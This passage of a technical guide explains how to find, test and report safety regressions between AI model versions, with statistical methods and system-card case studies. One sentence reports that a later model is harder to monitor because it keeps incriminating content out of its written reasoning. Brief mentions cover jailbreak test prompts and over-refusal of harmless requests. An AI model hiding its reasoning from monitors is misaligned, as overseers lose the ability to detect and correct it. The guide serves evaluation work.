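4. For each feature, collect up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. Keep the feature if the models' probabilities for these words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7.
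5. Have another language model describe what the words have in common, and correct or discard bad descriptions by hand.

Tjuatja and Neubig applied this to about 80 million words from websites, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. They compared six pairs of models from two open families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. In the table, 7B and 13B mean 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the Chat and DPO versions were trained further to make them better assistants. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text overall, so lower is better. The last two columns show the number of features in the paper's lists.

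| Model A | Model B | Perplexity, A | Perplexity, B | Features where A is better | Features where B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Llama 13B | 9.86 | 8.77 | 5 | 8 |
| OLMo 7B | OLMo 13B | 9.80 | 8.76 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 7B | Llama 7B Chat | 9.86 | 13.91 | 9 | 17 |
| OLMo 7B | OLMo 7B DPO | 9.80 | 12.76 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 7B | OLMo 7B | 9.86 | 9.80 | 29 | 16 |
| Llama 13B | OLMo 13B | 8.77 | 8.76 | 19 | 17 |

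The two pairs with almost identical perplexities had the most features. Llama was better at predicting tabs and opening quotation marks, while OLMo was better at spaces between sentences and some HTML code. The larger models in each family were better at unusual styles, such as dialect and nonstandard spelling. Llama Chat had much worse perplexity than the original model but was better on 17 of the 26 features, including "were" after "if you" and exclamation marks after emotional statements.

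The counts overstate how varied the differences are, because some features are near-duplicates. Four of the five features on which OLMo 7B beat OLMo 13B concern the same reference to illustrations in HTML files. Some differences between the model families may also come from how the models split text into words and symbols.

The features did help predict what the models write. Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings from the features for the two 13B models and counted them in 500 texts that each model generated freely. For six of them, the model that predicted the string better also used it significantly more often.

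BehaviorBox is better at suggesting differences than at measuring them. The two models' probabilities help define each feature, so part of the gap between the models comes from how the features are built, much as with the split on the old model's errors described earlier. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point also produced a partly different set of features. A developer should therefore test each description on new text.

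The method also requires access to word probabilities, and predicting words better doesn't make a model's responses safer. A developer could try replacing the probabilities with the two models' error scores on each prompt, but Tjuatja and Neubig did not test this.

### When people choose between responses

In some evaluations, people choose which of two responses they prefer instead of grading each one. If they are comparing only the old and new models, an ordinary regression tree is enough. The developer scores a preference for the old model as +1, a preference for the new model as −1 and a tie as 0.

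With three or more models, each person usually compares only two at a time. The Bradley–Terry model combines these choices by giving each AI model a strength. If two models have strengths a and b, then

probability of preferring the first = a / (a + b)

Bradley–Terry trees, which Carolin Strobl, Florian Wickelmaier and Achim Zeileis introduced in 2011, look for groups of people with different preferences. The method first estimates one set of model strengths for everyone. A model with twice the strength of another should win two thirds of their comparisons. The method then tests whether the strengths vary with any recorded attribute of the people, such as age. If they do, it splits the people on that attribute and repeats the process in each group. The final groups don't overlap, and each has its own ranking of the models.

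In *Discovering a Taste for the Unusual*, Rebelo de Sá, Duivesteijn and colleagues search for subgroups with unusual preferences instead of dividing everyone into groups. They use some measures to find subgroups with an unusual overall ranking, and another to find subgroups where a single option stands out.

People's preferences can be a poor guide to safety. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. In one cluster, which included many toxic requests, small models such as Alpaca 13B ranked far above GPT-4, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. A developer who used votes like these to measure safety would mistake a regression for an improvement.

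### Matching the method to the data

| Data | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes and known risks | Did these particular groups change? | Segments named in advance |
| Recorded attributes | Which groups account for the overall change? | Decision tree |
| Recorded attributes | Which groups changed, including overlapping ones? | Slice Finder, SliceLine or DivExplorer |
| Recorded attributes with gradual effects | How much change is likely for each input? | Forest |
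| Text or images without useful attributes | Which similar inputs changed together? | Domino or manifold compactness |
| Questions that test many skills | Which skills changed? | EvalTree |
| Existing text and word probabilities | What does each model predict better? | BehaviorBox |
| Choices among three or more models | Which people rank the models differently? | Bradley–Terry tree |

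## Deciding and reporting what a changed segment means for release

A developer who has confirmed that errors rose in one segment still has to decide whether to release the new model. The measurements show how large the rise might be, but not how much harm is acceptable. Two releases from 2026 show how OpenAI made this decision for topics it had chosen in advance.

### Gore and sexual content in GPT-5.5 Instant

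OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares a model released in May with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on the challenging prompts described earlier. Higher scores are better.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in error rate | Flagged as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.925 | 0.934 | −0.009 | No |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.927 | 0.957 | −0.030 | No |
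| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | +0.057 | No |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | +0.077 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | +0.006 | No |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | +0.164 | Yes |
| Sexual | 0.857 | 0.806 | +0.051 | Yes |
| Sexual/minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | +0.035 | No |

OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test, which ignores the prompts on which both models err or both succeed. If the models are equally good, each remaining pair is as likely to worsen as to improve, like a coin toss. With x worsened pairs and y improved pairs, the p-value is

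p = 2 × (chance that x + y fair tosses give at least as many heads as the larger of x and y)

with a maximum of 1. Six worsened pairs and two improved ones give a p-value of 0.29. Five flips in the same direction give 0.06 and six give 0.03, so no category with fewer than six flips can pass a 5% test.

This helps explain why OpenAI flagged sexual content but not hate, where the score fell further. The two hate scores could come from as few as 52 prompts, with 47 acceptable responses from the old model and 43 from the new one. With those counts, the lowest possible p-value is 0.125, which occurs if the new model did worse on four prompts and better on none.

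OpenAI describes the unflagged categories as "comparable", which it defines as not statistically significantly different. That is a weaker claim than "unchanged". If six of 52 hate prompts worsened and two improved, the 95% interval for the change in error would run from about −3 to +18 points, which is consistent with no change but also with a very large increase. Detecting a change of the measured size with 80% power would take about 200 prompts.

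The unflagged results are also worth checking as a group, because a single test on all the flips could detect a broad decline too small to detect in any one category. Four of the six categories got worse, and the average error rate across all six rose by 2.3 points. Scores also fell slightly in all four categories of a separate test with images, and from 0.995 to 0.963 in simulated conversations about emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI considered the image declines weak evidence and the emotional-reliance decline not significant.

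OpenAI released the model with added safeguards. A system outside the model is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, and users whom OpenAI believes may be under 18 get further restrictions on sexual content and gore. The age-based restriction is the only added safeguard OpenAI cites for gore, and it does not address the regression for adults. The scores in the table were measured without these safeguards, so they don't show how much the safeguards help.

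OpenAI also checked the model in online experiments before the full launch and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the online and offline results differed.

### A 40% rise in a rare violation

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also used replayed conversations to forecast violations in ordinary traffic. It expected about as many violations on average as with GPT-5.5, but found significant changes in two categories. Disallowed sexual content rose 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental-health responses fell roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

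The two relative changes are about the same size, but in absolute terms the rounded rates give 200 more violations involving sexual content per million responses and 100 fewer involving mental health. Relative changes help us notice that a model's behavior has shifted, while absolute changes show how many responses are affected. Both can hide a problem concentrated in one group of users. If a group's rate of sexual-content violations started at 1% and also rose by 40%, that group would see 4,000 more violations per million responses.

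OpenAI accepted the increase because the absolute rate remained low and the model met its safety bar. It concluded that the change did not materially alter the model's overall risk. The challenging prompts would not have revealed the increase, because Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content in that set.

OpenAI tested the forecast changes at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories. With ten unrelated categories and no real changes, the tests would produce one false positive on average, with a 65% chance of at least one and a 26% chance of two or more. The true figures would be somewhat lower because OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which has a false positive rate below the stated 10% when counts are small.

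The looser threshold makes real changes easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% with 80% power takes about 185,000 conversations per model at the 10% level, compared with 235,000 at the 5% level. The 10% level is reasonable for raising an alarm, but concluding that sexual content increased requires stronger evidence.

Fisher's test also treats the two models' results as separate samples. If both models answered the same conversations, a McNemar test could be more sensitive because it leaves out conversations where both broke the rules.

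### What later system cards break down

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra on par with or better than Sol overall, but the image tests showed a regression on hateful content, which OpenAI described as not statistically significant. The Astra card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A release can therefore improve on tests of its responses while getting worse in a way those tests don't measure.

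OpenAI tested Astra on six kinds of conversation with users under 18, with the protections for that age group switched on. Results improved in all six, most of all for eating disorders and for the category covering age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

Anthropic also reports many of its safety results by topic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and elections, but it puts multilingual performance under capabilities. The *System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports that the two models were broadly comparable on Anthropic's standard safety evaluations. In longer conversations, however, the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

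These breakdowns are much more informative than a single score, but a breakdown by topic would not isolate the long non-English conversations in the running example.

### Rules for deciding

One way to decide is to add up the changes, giving more weight to larger segments and more serious errors:

weighted change = s₁w₁D₁ + s₂w₂D₂ + … + sₘwₘDₘ

This is the earlier sum of share times change, with each term multiplied by sₖ, the severity of an error in that segment. In the running example, the weighted change is zero if all errors are equally serious. If errors in English medical conversations are twice as serious as the others, the weighted change is −0.4 points, which favors release. If errors in long non-English conversations are twice as serious as the others, it is +0.4 points. The severity weights determine the outcome, so the developer should set them before seeing the results.

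In the GPT-5.6 forecast, the two significant changes cancel out if a disallowed mental-health response is twice as serious as a disallowed sexual one. OpenAI does not publish a weight for comparing the two, and people could reasonably disagree about what it should be.

Another rule sets a maximum loss for each named segment, regardless of the average. With a limit of 3 points, the measured 8-point rise in long non-English conversations would block the release. But a release can pass even when the true loss exceeds the limit, because the measured loss may be smaller. If the true rise were 4 points, the estimate from 150 pairs would fall below 3 points about a third of the time.

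A stricter rule requires evidence that no segment got worse by more than a chosen margin M:

Dₖ + 1.96 × SEₖ < M

Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. It reverses the burden of proof, so a lack of data counts against release. If OpenAI's hate category had 52 prompts and the flips assumed above, it would pass a rule that blocks only significant regressions but fail one that requires ruling out a 5-point rise.

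With a margin of 2 points, long non-English conversations fail and the other three leaves in the running example pass. Long non-English conversations would fail even if their measured change were exactly zero, because 150 pairs give a margin of error of 2.8 points. An unchanged segment with 3% flips needs about 590 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing. Since long non-English conversations make up 5% of the data, a random estimation set would need about 11,800 conversations instead of 3,000.

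Requiring every segment to pass also gets harder to meet as the list grows. If each of 20 unchanged segments has an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time. The rule therefore works best for a short list of segments where errors could do serious harm, with enough extra prompts for each.

### When gains cannot offset a safety loss

*From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (Wu, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to software that plans a self-driving car's route over the next few seconds. The study compares a modified planner with the official version on 12,146 paired scenarios from NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives and gives better planners higher scores.

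| Measure | Official version | Modified version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.937 | 0.937 | +0.0004 |
| Progress along the route | 0.914 | 0.921 | +0.0067 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.982 | 0.985 | +0.0024 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.991 | 0.989 | −0.0022 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.963 | 0.955 | −0.0078 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.947 | 0.944 | −0.0028 |
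| Comfort | 0.999 | 0.999 | −0.0002 |

The total is flat because better progress offsets losses elsewhere. The formula gives progress and time to collision equal weight, so a planner can gain as much by driving further as it loses by leaving less time to avoid a crash.

Wu's rule requires both of the following:

change in total score ≥ η

change in each critical measure ≥ −ε

The threshold η is the smallest total gain worth having, and ε is the largest acceptable loss on any critical measure. The modified planner fails when ε is zero. It would pass only if the developer set η no higher than 0.0004 and ε no lower than 0.0078. The gain itself is doubtful, since its 95% interval runs from −0.0018 to +0.0028.

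A developer can apply the same rule to segments, although these measures describe aspects of driving rather than groups of users. The tolerance should be above zero, because a measure that hasn't really changed will still appear to fall about half the time. With four unrelated measures, a tolerance of zero would reject about 94% of harmless updates. The decline in comfort equals the loss of full marks in two of the 12,146 scenarios. Wu gives an interval for the total but not for the separate measures, so some of the other small declines may also be due to chance. Wu cautions that the benchmark can't show whether either planner is safe on real roads, partly because the other traffic doesn't react to the car.

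### Whether to rely on the average

The best argument for using the average is that it counts every error, whoever it affects. Suppose an update lowers the error rate by 1 point for 99% of users and raises it by 4 points for the other 1%. Among 100,000 conversations, there would be 990 fewer errors in the large group and 40 more in the small one. A rule that no group's error rate may rise by more than 3 points would block the update, resulting in 950 more errors overall than releasing it. The average can also be measured more precisely than the error rate of a small segment, so a chance result is less likely to block an update.

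But the gains and losses fall on different people, and a small group has little effect on a decision based on the average. The losses can also build up. Suppose five updates in a row each raise the error rate by 4 points for the same 1% of users and lower it by about 0.04 points for everyone else. The overall score stays flat each time, but the small group's error rate ends up 20 points higher.

A severity-weighted average can account for differences in harm, but not for this repeated loss to the same people. A developer can use the weighted average for most changes and set firm limits for a few segments, such as children or people discussing suicide. A segment that a tree discovers won't have a limit yet, so a rise there should first lead to more testing. If new data confirm the rise, the developer can apply the limit it set for a segment with comparable harm.

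### Responding to a confirmed regression

| Response | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Trains the model further on similar conversations | Errors may rise elsewhere |
| Safeguard | Adds a filter or extra instructions | Protection may not reach every user or product |
| Restrict | Keeps the old model for the affected segment | Two models to run and maintain |
| Delay | Collects more data or releases to a few users first | Other users wait longer for improvements |
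| Accept | Releases the model and monitors it | Affected users bear the loss |

A fix produces another new model, so the developer has to repeat the whole comparison. The comparison should include harmless requests, because training a model to avoid unsafe responses can also make it refuse requests it should answer. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones.

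Safeguards need testing in the affected segment too. A filter that works well in English may miss violations in other languages, and protections for children depend on recognizing which users are children. Coverage can also differ between products. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions in its chat website's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Companies that use the model through the API without that prompt don't get that benefit.

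Restricting the new model could work well in the running example. If the old model kept handling long non-English conversations, the pooled error rate would fall from 3.61% to 3.21%, because the developer would keep the medical improvement and avoid the regression. The rule is practical because the developer knows the language and number of turns before either model responds. But a non-English conversation would switch models at its sixth turn, and the old model would have to continue from the new model's replies. The developer hasn't tested that combination and would need to do so before adopting the rule.

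Delaying a release makes sense when the evidence is too weak to choose another response. One of Wu's other planners scored 0.009 higher than the reference planner on the first 512 scenarios, with an interval above zero. On all 12,146 scenarios, it scored 0.0007 lower, with an interval that included zero. A developer who had stopped after the first 512 would have reported an improvement that the full set did not confirm.

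Accepting a regression can also be reasonable if the harm is minor or the alternatives are worse. The developer should disclose that it accepted the regression, explain why, and state what later result would change the decision.

### What to report

Readers can't judge a discovered segment without knowing how the developer found it. A useful report includes:

- the attributes searched, how the developer recorded them, and any groups of users missing from the data
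- the number of candidate splits, the minimum leaf size and the pruning penalty
- the source and size of the growing, pruning and estimation sets, and whether any user appears in more than one
- the number of pairs in each final segment, with counts of worsened and improved pairs
- both models' error rates, the change in error and its interval, with any correction for multiple tests
- the segments that pruning or later tests rejected, and any earlier searches
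- how accurate the grader is for each model and, where possible, each segment
- the decision rule, when the developer chose it, and the response

If the developer in the running example searched 20 yes-or-no attributes, they should report that these define 9,920 segments of up to three attributes. They should also list the false leaf for very short prompts, which pruning removed. Listing rejected segments helps readers see how often the search produced results that did not last.

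Wu tested 432 configurations for recalibrating a planner. Four improved the average score, but none improved it on both halves of the validation data with both random seeds. Reporting only those four averages would have made the recalibration look successful.

The developer should also keep the records behind the report. Wu recommends saving scenario identifiers, individual scores, software versions, random seeds, records of missing results and the script that calculates the totals. For a language model, the developer should also save both responses and their grades. In one of Wu's early experiments, the planner kept choosing the same routes after training, but nobody could tell why because nobody had saved the scores for the alternatives.

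Publishing an exact description of the conversations in which a model gives dangerous advice could help people get that advice, and publishing details of a very small segment could reveal something about its users. The developer can instead describe such segments more broadly in public and give outside evaluators the full results.

### Turning a discovered segment into a fixed test

After finding a segment, a developer can use it as a named segment for every later release, with all the advantages of segments chosen in advance. In the running example, the developer could collect 600 new long non-English conversations and run every future model on them.

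The fixed test should keep the original model's 4% error rate as the target for later models. The error rate rose to 12% after the update. If the next model's rate is also 12%, comparing it only with the current model will show no regression, and the higher rate will be accepted as the baseline.

The test should include conversations that both models handled well, as well as the failures that revealed the problem. A set of only one model's failures gives that model a score of zero, so almost any successor will appear better. OpenAI notes a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were expected.

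If the developer trains the next model on the 600 test conversations, the model may learn good responses to them without improving on others like them, and its score would no longer show how it handles the segment. The developer should train on separate conversations from different users, and keep close copies and translations of the test conversations out of the training data.

A stronger check uses test material from a different source. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model whose prompts it had not used in training. Good results on that half are better evidence that the model learned a general defense rather than the patterns in one attacker's prompts. For long non-English conversations, the developer could leave a few languages out of the extra training and check whether errors also decrease in those languages.

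A developer can also make a test misleading by using it to choose between versions of a model, even if the test never appears in the training data. Suppose 20 versions all have a true error rate of 4% in the segment, and the developer releases the one that does best on the 600 conversations. If the versions' results vary independently, the chosen version's measured error rate will be about 2.5% by chance. The developer can keep the original 600 for comparing releases over time, but should measure the chosen version on a fresh sample not used in the selection.
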